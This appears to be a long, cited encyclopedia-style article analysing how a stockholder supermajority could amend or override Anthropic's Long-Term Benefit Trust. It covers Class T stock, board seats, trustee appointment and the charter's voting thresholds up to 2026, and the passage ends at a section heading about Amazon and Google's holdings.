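# The Stockholder Supermajority Override of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

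## The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock that gives it power

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco and best known for its Claude models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust") has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company, and has the right to elect most of Anthropic's board of directors. Under some conditions, the company's stockholders can take that power away, because a large enough supermajority of them may change the Trust without the trustees' consent. A supermajority is a required share of votes well above half, such as 75% or 85%.

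### Why a company would want such a trust

A corporation's board of directors picks the chief executive and supervises the managers, who hire the staff and run the business. The directors answer to stockholders. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the usual tools of accountability all favour stockholders' financial interests.

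Anthropic had already reduced that pressure by becoming a public benefit corporation. The directors of this kind of for-profit company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and a specific public benefit. The company names that benefit in its charter, the certificate of incorporation it files with the State of Delaware. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

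The form lets a board put the public's interest ahead of some profit, for example by holding back a dangerous model, but stockholders who dislike the decision can still vote the board out. The public, which might have benefited from the decision, has no vote. Anthropic responded by creating a stockholder with no financial stake and letting it elect directors.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, such as a person's children, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries and serves a stated purpose instead. This trust's purpose mirrors Anthropic's own. The trustees must use their powers so that the company balances profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

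Because the trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to hold the trustees to their duties. Delaware's purpose trust statute lets the trust agreement name enforcers. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but not members of the public. All three writers were Anthropic's outside counsel on the trust's design, so their account is informed but not independent.

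### From the trustees to the managers

The trust agreement governs the trustees, who hold a special stock called Class T. This stock lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, who oversee management with the rest of the board.

Stock can do this job because a company can separate the two kinds of rights that a share usually combines. Voting rights let the holder take part in stockholder decisions, especially the election of directors. Economic rights give the holder a claim on the company's profits and on its value if somebody buys it. Anthropic's Class N stock has economic rights and no vote except where the law requires one. Class T stock is nearly the opposite. According to Morley and colleagues, it originally had a very small financial claim. It has none in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public.

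Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a reverse split on 17 September 2026 merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. The number of shares does not affect the Trust's power, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class as a whole. The share has no expiry date.

Its powers are narrow, though. The Class T share elects and removes the "Class T directors" but has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Since the stock market listing of November 2026, a company owned by the co-founders has held 50.1% of that general vote.

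The charter also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous loops (2026), gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. In the 2024 version of the charter, the notice period for a transfer of half or more of the voting power was five calendar days. The right to notice does not let the trustees veto an action, so those who object have to act through the directors they elect, and five days is a short time to do so.

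Suppose the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a model without adequate testing. They could not order a delay, but they could raise their concerns with the directors and replace the ones they had elected if those directors would not act. A majority of the board could then instruct the chief executive or appoint a new one. Anthropic expects the trustees to work on long-range matters, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before rushing to market. It does not expect them to get involved in everyday commercial decisions.

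The trustees need information about the company to do any of this. A separate agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

### How the Trust's share of the board grew

A forerunner of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the documents for Anthropic's 2021 Series A funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time before then to rework the legal structure. When its Series C round closed in May 2023, the company amended its charter and created the Class T stock, along with a board seat for Series C and later investors.

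The Trust began with the right to elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three, either with time or once the company had raised enough money. Anthropic reasoned partly that the structure was untried, so it made sense to leave room for correction while the Trust's power was small. The company also believed that a young firm works best with few parties to consult, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow.

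*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the site AI Lab Watch, dates the Trust's second board seat to July 2024 and its third to November 2024. The November date is the charter's "Final Phase-In Date". A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy quoted the definition as the earlier of 24 May 2027 and the day eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has raised $6 billion in total. The fundraising condition was met first, which puts the board's determination at about March 2024. The Trust gained its right to a majority about two and a half years before the fixed deadline.

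The Trust was slow to use its right to elect directors. It was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but that director, Jay Kreps, was not announced until May 2024.

A bare majority of the board was not always enough. Under some earlier versions of the charter, loops notes, certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement needed the approval of either the preferred investors' director or 61% of the board. Three directors out of five are only 60%, so three directors from the Trust could not have approved those matters alone. The charter of September 2026 no longer contains the rule, although loops thinks a private agreement with investors probably still gives their director some powers.

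The board has since grown to seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus, reports that the Trust's right to elect four of them began in February 2026. Filling one of those four seats requires additional approval, so the trustees may not be entirely free to choose who holds it.

On 7 October 2026, the date of the list loops compiled, the directors who did not hold Trust seats were chief executive Dario Amodei, president and board chair Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred investors elected. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the Trust's seats, and the fourth had been vacant since Kreps resigned in May.

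Because of that vacancy, the trustees did not have the board majority they were entitled to. Anthropic's registration statement describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, and four of the seven seats are Class T seats. But with one of those four empty, the board had three directors from the Trust and three others. The charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

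Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its initial public offering, in which investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares, the ordinary voting stock, at $83 each. The listing brought in many new stockholders and left the Trust's right to four seats in place.

### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, which Morley and colleagues compare to the way a non-profit hospital's directors appoint new directors. A majority of the sitting trustees makes each appointment. Terms last one year, and trustees may renew them without limit, according to Zinner.

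The short term is meant to make trustees regularly reassess one another, and it does not give stockholders a yearly say. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but the trustees make the decision. In the final prospectus, this consultation takes the form of advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee.

Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust, is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Richard Fontaine, also a trustee, heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the Trust itself appointed him and stressed that trustees hold no equity in the company. The newest member is the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs,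 whose arrival Kahn (2026) covered.

The fifth trustee seat has been vacant since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The ban on trustees holding equity evidently does not stop them from later working for the company. With four trustees in office, three votes are enough to choose the next one.

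### Two documents, two places to weaken the Trust

The structure rests on two separate documents, the charter and the trust agreement. The charter defines each class of stock, including Class T, and sets out what Class T can vote on and how many directors it elects. Anybody can order a copy of the charter from the State of Delaware, which is how AI Lab Watch read it in 2024.

The trust agreement is the contract that creates the Trust and sets the trustees' powers, their duties and the rules for amending those terms. The Trust did not have to file it publicly, and loops was still asking Anthropic to publish it six weeks before the listing.

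An amendment to the company's charter could weaken the Trust. For example, it could enlarge the board from seven seats to eleven and let other stockholders fill the new ones. The Trust would still elect four directors, but they would be a minority. More directly, an amendment could cut the number of directors that Class T elects.

An amendment to the trust agreement could do as much damage as a change to the stock. The charter would stay the same, and the Class T share would still elect four of the seven directors. But the new terms might let someone else appoint the trustees, let stockholders dismiss them, or require them to vote as another party directed.

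Protection in one document therefore doesn't guarantee protection in the other. As loops reads the September 2026 charter, nobody can convert Class T into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent, so any way to dismantle the Trust against the trustees' wishes must be in the trust agreement. Two years earlier, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had similarly concluded that the charter would protect the Trust well from charter amendments, but not necessarily from changes to the trust agreement.

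The charter mentions a Voting Agreement, to which the Trust appears to be a party. It too was unpublished in October 2026. According to loops, it might commit the trustees to choosing directors in a particular way, which would limit them even if both main documents stayed the same.

The lawyers who designed the arrangement knew that its documents had to be consistent with one another. According to Morley and colleagues, the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all follow the same set of procedures for any amendment that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. One of those procedures allows a supermajority of stockholders to approve such an amendment without any trustee's agreement.

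## What the trust agreement lets stockholders change without the trustees

The trust agreement contains the rules for amending the Trust. Anthropic did not publish it for more than three years, so outsiders had to rely on what the company and its lawyers said about it.

### What outsiders could read before the listing

Most of the public's knowledge of the Trust came from two short texts published in autumn 2023. In September, Anthropic announced the Trust and mentioned that stockholders could sometimes change it against the trustees' wishes. A month later, Morley and colleagues listed the ways to amend it. Together, the texts described the Trust's purpose, how trustees are appointed and how long they serve, and who could amend or enforce the agreement.

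Neither text specified the size of any supermajority, or how much stock a group of investors had to hold, and for how long, before it could enforce the agreement. Morley and colleagues wrote that their procedures covered amendments that could "materially alter" the Trust or its rights, but did not explain what counted as a material alteration or who would decide.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from AI Lab Watch, objected to these gaps, arguing that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The charter answered some questions about the Class T stock, but readers still could not tell what stockholders might do to the trust agreement behind it.

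Anthropic had still not disclosed the provisions governing the Trust when it began seeking public investors, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Theo Francis. Bilanz published a German version, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, on 22 October 2026.

Four days later Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" among them. The agreement therefore became public only with that filing. The 2023 descriptions are still useful as the designers' own account of the amendment rules at the time, but the agreement filed in 2026 may differ.

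### Three ways to amend the Trust

According to the lawyers, the trustees and the stockholders can approve a material amendment together. The lawyers mention no time limit for doing this and don't say what percentage of the stockholder vote is needed. They use the word "supermajority" only for amendments made without the trustees, so an ordinary majority may be enough when the trustees also approve.

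Trustee consent here means the consent of the "Voting Trustees", who number up to five and exercise the Trust's powers. The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow powers are meant to keep the Trust subject to Delaware law and Delaware's courts. None of the amendment procedures that Morley and colleagues describe requires the administrative trustee's consent.

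The trustees could also amend the Trust with the approval of the company's directors, without asking stockholders, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Morley and colleagues do not give a reason for the cut-off, but it is probably that the directors' approval checks the trustees only while someone else chooses most of the directors. Without the cut-off, the trustees could have expanded their own powers with the approval of directors they had chosen and could remove.

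Based on AI Lab Watch's date for the Trust's third board seat, this route closed in November 2024. Fourteen months earlier, Anthropic had written that it expected most adjustments to come from agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders.

The remaining route is the override, which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the Trust without any trustee's consent. The lawyers do not limit it to a particular kind of amendment, and like the other two routes, it applies to changes that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. Both 2023 texts call it a failsafe, and Morley and colleagues add that it protects stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions.

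With the directors' route closed, every material amendment needs stockholders' votes. The trustees cannot abolish the override or make it harder to use unless stockholders agree to limit their own power, even if the trustees come to think the lawyers struck the wrong balance in 2023. Enough stockholders, however, can cut back the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers' description of the override does not mention a board vote. In 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required the approval of at least 75% of the directors, as well as a stockholder vote, to amend its provisions on the Trust. Directors elected by the Trust could have blocked such an amendment once they held a majority of the board. If the trust agreement has no similar requirement, stockholders who wanted to weaken the Trust would have had good reason to amend that agreement first.

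It is also unclear whether the override ever worked the same way in every document. The harmonised procedures that Morley and colleagues described in 2023 suggest that it did, but loops found no provision in the September 2026 charter that would let other stockholders override the Trust.

Both accounts may be accurate for their dates, because Anthropic amended its charter several times in between. The 2024 post found a stockholder threshold in the charter for changing the provisions on the Trust. It said that Anthropic's public description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to that threshold, and suggested that the company might have meant the trust agreement.

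### Why the required supermajority rises

Anthropic wanted a Trust that investors could not easily undo when the trustees' judgment mattered most. It also wanted to be able to fix mistakes in the Trust's design, because it regarded the Trust as an experiment and thought it unlikely that anyone would get such a structure right at the first attempt. These aims conflicted, since a low threshold for amendments would have made mistakes easy to fix but would also have made the Trust easy to dismantle.

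Anthropic says the required supermajorities start lower and increase as the Trust's power phases in. The company reasoned that experience would reduce the need for changes while the stakes grew. Morley and colleagues gave nearly the same reason, but they wrote that the threshold grows "over time" and did not tie it to the Trust's gains in board seats.

A higher threshold also gives more power to anyone who wants to keep the Trust as it is. If an amendment needs 75% of the vote, opponents who hold just over 25% can stop it. If the threshold rises to 85%, they need just over 15%. Holders of such a blocking stake can protect the Trust by withholding their votes. They may do so only because they distrust the investors proposing the change, even if they don't care about the Trust's purpose.

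How well this design worked depends on what made the threshold rise. If it rose with the Trust's board seats, it presumably reached its maximum when the Trust gained its third seat. Fundraising had brought that date forward, and by then the trustees had put only one director on the board. The threshold would therefore have been at its highest well before the company had the experience that was supposed to justify it.

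The argument from rising stakes is stronger. Fundraising is a crude but reasonable measure of the stakes, though a poor measure of how well anyone understands a new kind of trust. The more money an AI company raises, the more computing power it can buy and the more capable its models are likely to become.

### The reported 85% figure

Holders of 85% of the voting power can remove the Trust, according to a 2026 newspaper feature that cited an unnamed person familiar with the structure. Dealroom, a start-up data company, carried a summary of the article. A single anonymous source is weak evidence for a legal threshold, and a summary is not a reliable source for its exact terms. Still, the figure is plausible for a supermajority that was supposed to become hard to reach once the Trust had its full powers.

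"Voting power" usually means all the votes that stockholders could cast, whether or not they cast them. On that reading, not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the holders of 90% of the voting power took part, just over 94% of the votes cast would have to favour removal. If the holders of less than 85% took part, removal would fail even if all of them voted for it.

The 85% figure may not apply to smaller changes. Anthropic's announcement referred to "a series" of failsafe provisions and to supermajorities in the plural. The plural could simply reflect a threshold that rises in stages, but it could also mean that different changes need different majorities. If so, abolishing the Trust might require 85%, while changing how trustees are appointed, for example, might require less. A determined group of investors would then look for the amendment that needed the smallest majority and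 still gave them what they wanted.

The figure may also no longer apply, because the company's listing changed who holds the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the registration statement as letting the co-founders overrule the Trust with the employees' help.

### Four things an override could do

A 2024 AI Lab Watch post said that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the Trust. The published wording supports some of these powers more strongly than others.

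The published descriptions of the override plainly support rewriting the trustees' powers. Anthropic wrote of changes to "the Trust and its powers", and Morley and colleagues described amendments that materially alter the Trust or its rights. Stockholders with enough votes could leave the trustees in office but reduce their freedom to act. For example, they could require the trustees to get the company's approval for new trustees, instead of only consulting it. They could also limit the trustees' access to information or instruct them differently on how to weigh profit against the company's mission.

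Neither of the 2023 texts mentions a stockholder vote to dismiss a trustee or choose a new one. But the rules for appointing trustees are terms of the Trust, so a supermajority could presumably amend them to let stockholders choose the next trustees, and could end the current trustees' terms early in the same amendment.

Whether stockholders can end the Trust must also be inferred. "Changes" and "alter" do not usually mean abolition, and loops wrote only that the trust agreement "presumably" must let some large majority dissolve the Trust. The 85% report also suggests that stockholders can end it, since the newspaper's source described removing the Trust. Lichtenberg notes that the Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust's power over the board will not lapse on its own.

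KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that Anthropic's filing provides for the possible disappearance of Class T stock. Anthropic said it wanted to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The filing also covers the case in which someone with no commitment to the company's mission acquires the stock. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

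The choice between ending the Trust and amending it may not matter much to stockholders. An amendment that took away the trustees' right to vote the Class T share would leave the Trust and its trustees in place but with no influence over the company. If abolishing the Trust required more votes than amending it, such an amendment would be the obvious alternative.

Nothing in either published 2023 text lets a supermajority of stockholders reverse a single decision by the trustees and leave the rest of the arrangement in place. Suppose the trustees elected a director whom investors considered hostile to growth. To undo the election, stockholders would first have to amend the Trust, for instance by transferring the right to elect and remove Class T directors to someone else. The new holder of that right could then remove the director.

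The board or the managers, rather than the Trust, would make many of the decisions that investors might want to reverse, such as delaying a model's release. Investors who objected to such a decision would have to change the Trust, then the directors, and then perhaps the chief executive, which is a slower process than the word "overrule" suggests.

### The right to enforce the trust agreement

The clause that lets the company and its large, long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement looks at first like a second override. In 2024, some of the Trust's critics worried that large investors could use this right to subdue the trustees without assembling a supermajority.

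Enforcing a trust means asking a court to hold the trustees to its terms. A state's attorney general can do this for a charity, but courts traditionally refused to recognise most private purpose trusts because nobody could bring the trustees to court. Delaware's purpose trust statute changed that. Morley and colleagues cite section 3556(c) of title 12 of the Delaware Code as the provision that permits Anthropic's clause, without which the trust, like any private purpose trust, would have nobody to enforce it.

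This supports the usual reply to the critics that the clause matters only if the trustees break the rules. An enforcer has to show a judge that the trustees have breached the agreement or their duties. For example, investors with a large enough holding could go to court if a trustee took money from a rival company in return for electing its candidate to the board. They would ordinarily have no case if the trustees had honestly chosen a director the investors thought too cautious. By contrast, stockholders with enough votes can use the override without accusing the trustees of anything.

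The reply is less reassuring where the rules are vague. The trustees have a duty to see that Anthropic balances profit with its mission, and investors could claim they breached it by electing directors who gave too little weight to profit. Courts usually give trustees wide latitude on matters a trust leaves to their judgment, so such a claim would probably fail unless the trustees had acted in bad faith or disregarded profit altogether. A lawsuit could still take up their time and worry them, and a trustee who expected one might prefer a safer choice of director.

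The pressure would also come mostly from large investors, who can sue trustees for neglecting profit. Members of the public have no right to sue them for neglecting safety. The company could sue over either, but its board would normally make that decision, and the trustees are entitled to elect most of the board. Trustees who became careless about Anthropic's mission would therefore have little to fear from this clause.

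The holding requirements make it harder for an investor to buy shares just to start a lawsuit. How much harder depends on the required percentage and holding period, which the 2023 account does not give. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported ahead of the listing, even a 1% requirement would mean a $15 billion stake, although several investors could combine their holdings to reach it.

Winning in court would not give those investors control of the Trust either. A judge can order trustees to follow a trust's terms and can remove a trustee for a serious breach, but under the appointment rules Anthropic described, the remaining trustees would choose the successor. To choose the successor themselves, investors would still need an amendment, which requires a supermajority if the trustees don't consent.

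## Voting thresholds in the company charter, 2023 to 2026

Until October 2026, outsiders could find exact voting figures for changing the Trust only in the charter. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Lab Watch posts, quoted the definition of the "Transfer Approval Threshold", the stockholder vote Anthropic needed to amend the provisions on Class T stock.

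### Two ways to reach the threshold

Stockholders could reach the threshold by two routes. The group route required approval from three groups voting separately: the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock, and the holders of all other voting preferred stock. Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock if the company is sold or closed. The combined route put all the votes that stockholders could cast on general matters into a single count. The requirements changed in November 2025.

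| Period | Group route (all three groups must approve) | Combined route |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A stock, and a majority of the votes of other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of all general votes |
| From November 2025 | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, at least 50% of the Series A stock, and at least 75% of the votes of other voting preferred stock | At least 85% of all general votes |

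Neither route counted non-voting preferred stock, so investors who held only that kind had no say, however much they had invested. The combined route also excluded any votes attached to Class T stock, so the trustees could not vote their own stock in that count to help defeat an amendment. The percentages applied to all outstanding stock, not just the votes cast.

The charter left the definition of "Founders" to the unpublished Voting Agreement, so if a co-founder left the company or gave shares away, outsiders could not tell whether those shares still counted toward the founders' group.

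The definition changed only once, in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a third director. The stockholders' threshold therefore did not rise with each new seat, although a reader of Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* might have expected it to. During that year, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board while the easier thresholds still applied. This looks like a deliberate trial period, in which stockholders could see how a board with a Trust majority worked before it became harder for them to change the arrangement. If Anthropic had raised money more slowly, the higher thresholds would not have applied until 24 May 2028, a year after the fixed deadline for the last phase-in.

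One requirement became slightly easier to meet in November 2025. Until then, the group route needed more than half of the Series A stock, but afterwards exactly half was enough.

### How the routes compare

The group route could take far fewer votes than the 75% and 85% thresholds. In a hypothetical company with 100 general votes, the founders hold 20, employees and other common stockholders hold 10, Series A investors hold 10, and later investors with voting preferred stock hold 60. Before November 2025, the group route would have needed just over half of the votes held by each of three groups, which means just over 10 from the founders, 5 from Series A investors and 30 from later investors, or about 45 of the 100 votes.

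From November 2025, the group route at the same company would have required 15 votes from the founders, 5 from Series A and 45 from the later investors, for a total of 65, while the combined route would have required 85. The group route never required more than 75% of the general vote, whatever the mix of stock, because none of its three tests had a threshold above 75%.

The group route's disadvantage was that any one group could block it. If the Series A investors in the example all refused, supporters of an amendment would have to use the combined route and find 85 votes among the remaining 90. The combined route was therefore a way around a small group that held out, but not a large one. The founders could block both routes by withholding their 20 votes, since only 80 would remain.

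People who wanted to protect the Trust had to block both routes. From November 2025, blocking the combined route took more than 15% of the general vote. Blocking the group route took any one of three holdings: more than a quarter of the founders' stock, more than half of the Series A stock, or more than a quarter of the votes of other voting preferred stock. A single founder with 30% of the founders' stock could have blocked the group route but still lost through the combined route if that stock carried only 6% of the general vote.

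The threshold's strength in practice depended on who owned each kind of stock, which Stein-Perlman did not know in 2024. He thought the threshold in force until November 2025 was "pretty low" and would not judge the later one. He then tried to work out the holdings but gave up, partly because only some Series C shares carried votes and no public source showed which investors held them. He nevertheless wrote, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, that he now tentatively considered the threshold "super reasonable". He offered to share his rough notes privately but did not publish the calculation, so his change of mind is weak evidence.

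The company could also change the balance of votes by issuing new stock. Suppose opponents of an amendment held 16 of 100 general votes, just enough to stop the combined route. If Anthropic sold stock carrying 10 new votes to a supporter of the amendment, the opponents would hold 16 of 110 votes, or about 14.5%, and could no longer stop it. The charter would not have required advance notice to the trustees, because its notice rule covered only sales and transfers of half or more of the voting power. Stein-Perlman wished the threshold were 2%, but said he did not know how much such a rule would burden the company.

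According to loops, the board could issue stock by a simple majority vote if the charter had already authorised it. A board with a working majority of Trust-elected directors could therefore refuse to dilute a blocking stake friendly to the Trust. In October 2026 the board was split three to three, and the chief executive's deciding vote could have approved a stock issue over the objections of all three Trust-elected directors. The trustees could have prevented this by filling their vacant board seat.

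### The approval of 75% of the board

Under Delaware law, stockholders could not change the charter by themselves, because the board must adopt a resolution proposing an amendment before stockholders vote on it. A commenter on the 2024 post asked how stockholders could call a vote to undo the Class T stock once the Trust had chosen three directors. They could not do so without that board resolution.

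At the board stage, an ordinary amendment needs only a majority vote. Stein-Perlman reported that the charter required at least 75% of the board, as well as the Transfer Approval Threshold, to change the Class T provisions. The same two requirements applied to changes to the article on amendments. Otherwise, opponents of the Trust could have repealed the special rule by an easier vote and then changed the Class T provisions under the ordinary rule.

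On a full board of five, 75% is 3.75 directors, so four had to agree. If the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to vote for the amendment. On a full board of seven, 75% is 5.25 directors, so six have to agree. If the Trust has elected four of the seven, at least three of those four would have to vote for the amendment. On either board, two directors can block the amendment by voting no.

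Two directors willing to refuse were therefore enough to give the trustees this protection, even without a board majority. Directors owe their duties to the company and do not have to vote as the trustees wish, but trustees who expected a hostile amendment could replace a wavering director. Two directors whom the Trust had not elected could also block an amendment that would have strengthened the Trust.

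These figures assume that every seat is filled. Some seats were empty for much of the Trust's history, and the figures for those periods depend on whether the rule counted all seats or only sitting directors. Stein-Perlman's paraphrase, "75% of the board", could mean either. The charter's old 61% rule on investor matters explicitly counted the directors then serving, and the 75% rule may have done the same.

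The difference between counting seats and counting sitting directors was greatest before Reed Hastings joined the board in 2025. When Chris Liddell was appointed, Anthropic listed the five directors he was joining as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps and Hastings. So before Hastings joined, four people sat on a board of five seats, and the trustees had elected only Kreps. If the rule counted seats, an amendment needed four votes, so Kreps alone could have blocked it. If it counted sitting directors, an amendment needed only three votes, and the other directors could have approved it without him.

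The lower stockholder thresholds applied throughout that period. On the less favourable count, the trustees lost their protection on the board because they were slow to choose directors, and they were without it just when the stockholder vote was easiest to win. The charter may still have protected them by requiring their consent.

By October 2026 the vacancy left by Kreps mattered less. The board had seven seats and six directors, three of them elected by the Trust. If the 75% rule was still in the charter and counted seats, an amendment needed the votes of all six directors. If it counted only sitting directors, an amendment needed five votes, including at least two from directors elected by the Trust.

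### The consent of the Trust

Class T stock would lose its special right to elect directors if it became ordinary common stock. Article IV(D)(4)(b) of the charter allowed this conversion only if the Trust agreed. Stein-Perlman read this to mean that Class T stock would exist forever unless the trustees chose to convert it.

Stein-Perlman understood Article IV(D)(5)(a) to prevent Anthropic from disempowering the holder of the Class T stock for as long as the stock existed. Together, the two clauses would mean that nobody could weaken the Trust through the charter without its consent. But he noticed that the article on amendments, which he numbers both IX and XI in his post, set out the votes needed to change the Class T provisions. If Anthropic could never use those votes against the Trust, their purpose is unclear. He called his own reading "crazy", suspected that he had misunderstood the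 clause, and later commented that he was still confused.

The two articles are compatible if the charter required the Transfer Approval Threshold and the 75% board vote in addition to the Trust's consent. The trustees then could not have given away the Trust's power in a private deal with the managers, because the founders and investors would also have had to approve. The charter's layout supports this reading, since it defines the threshold in the same section as the rule on converting Class T stock. The threshold's name also supports it, because it suggests a vote to approve a transfer more than a vote to overrule someone.

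Section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation statute gives the holders of a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would change the special rights of that class for the worse, even if the charter gives them no such vote. The Trust holds all of the Class T stock, so an amendment that reduced the number of directors the stock elects would need the Trust's approval, however many other stockholders supported it.

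The charter can also be read as less protective. Article IV(D)(5)(a) was itself one of the Class T provisions, so the company might have tried to repeal it with the special votes and then act against the Trust. The statute would probably block this too, because the repeal would take away a right that belonged to Class T alone.

The statute protects the Trust less against an enlarged board. Adding seats would not change the Trust's right to elect the same number of directors as before, and Delaware courts have tended to distinguish a change in a class's rights from a change in its relative position. The rules on the board's composition were in Article VIII(B), outside the provisions that the special amendment votes covered. Stein-Perlman at first thought this was a loophole, then decided that Article IV(D)(5)(a) closed it. The Trust's protection against added seats therefore depended largely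 on the clause he found hardest to interpret. He is not a corporate lawyer, and he urged someone with that expertise to read the document.

These approval requirements protect the Trust as an institution more than the people who run it. If stockholders first used the trust agreement to install new trustees, those trustees could give the Trust's consent to a conversion. The other approvals would still be required, but the one that made the charter so secure would be up to people the stockholders had chosen.

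### The September 2026 charter

Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026 while it prepared for the listing, and loops described the result on 7 October. The reverse split left the Trust with a single Class T share but did not change its voting power. Removing the 61% rule mattered more, because the rule had allowed the preferred investors' director to hold up certain decisions that the Trust's directors supported.

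That director kept a smaller power. The charter's anti-dilution provisions applied if the board issued certain kinds of stock, such as stock for a new employee option plan, without the director's approval. Such provisions usually compensate existing preferred stockholders by letting them convert their shares into more common stock. They can make the new issue expensive but do not forbid it.

This charter also had a larger board than the 2024 version, with seven seats instead of five. The common stockholders' seats had gone from one to two and the Trust's from three to four, while the preferred investors still had one. The Trust's share of the seats fell from 60% to about 57%, still a majority.

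The amendment did not give the co-founders their special votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* cited people familiar with the plan, who described a separate request for stockholders to approve founder shares. loops expected a second amendment just before the offering closed, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirmed that timing for the Class F share.

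loops found no stockholder override in the September charter, but the conversion clause was still there. It required the Trust's consent plus a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops gives no percentages, so it is unclear whether the 2024 figures still applied, though the use of several classes does resemble the old group route. loops read the stockholder vote as required in addition to the Trust's consent, a reading that also best fits the 2024 text.

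For the charter provisions, it is sound to infer that any override must be in the trust agreement, unless the Voting Agreement requires the trustees to vote their stock in a certain way. In that case, the Trust could formally consent without freely choosing to.

### What "85%" refers to

People who quote 85% as the vote needed to override the Trust may be combining two rules. From November 2025, a combined vote of 85% was one way to obtain a stockholder approval under the charter. The board's approval was still required, and the Trust's probably was too. Investors with 85% of the general vote could not have used the charter alone to override trustees who opposed them.

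An anonymous source's report that holders of 85% of the voting power can remove the Trust may still be right. The company's lawyers gave the main documents common amendment procedures, and they may also have copied the charter's stockholder thresholds into the trust agreement. If they did, 85% of the voting power would be enough to override the trustees. But the lawyers would probably have copied the group route too, and stockholders would then have needed no more than 75% of the general vote if the founders and both groups of investors agreed. In that case, the 85% figure alone would overstate how well the Trust was protected.

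The source might also have taken the figure from the old charter and assumed that it applied to the whole Trust. Only the text of the trust agreement can settle which explanation is correct, because the match between the two numbers is not enough. A figure from the 2024 charter also needs a date, since Anthropic adopted a new charter at the listing.

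## Whether Amazon, Google and other large investors could reach the thresholds

A high threshold protects the Trust only if no small group of like-minded investors has enough votes to meet it. In May 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that a few investors, "perhaps Amazon and Google", might control so many of Anthropic's shares that a supermajority would be easy to reach. Both companies were major investors in Anthropic, and they sell AI models that compete with Claude.

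A commenter on the post shared the concern and suggested weighting each stockholder's votes by the square root of its holding. An investor with 100 times as many shares as an employee would then have only ten times as many votes. Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon and Google turned out to be simpler and stricter, because the stock they held had no votes.

### What Amazon and Google held before the listing

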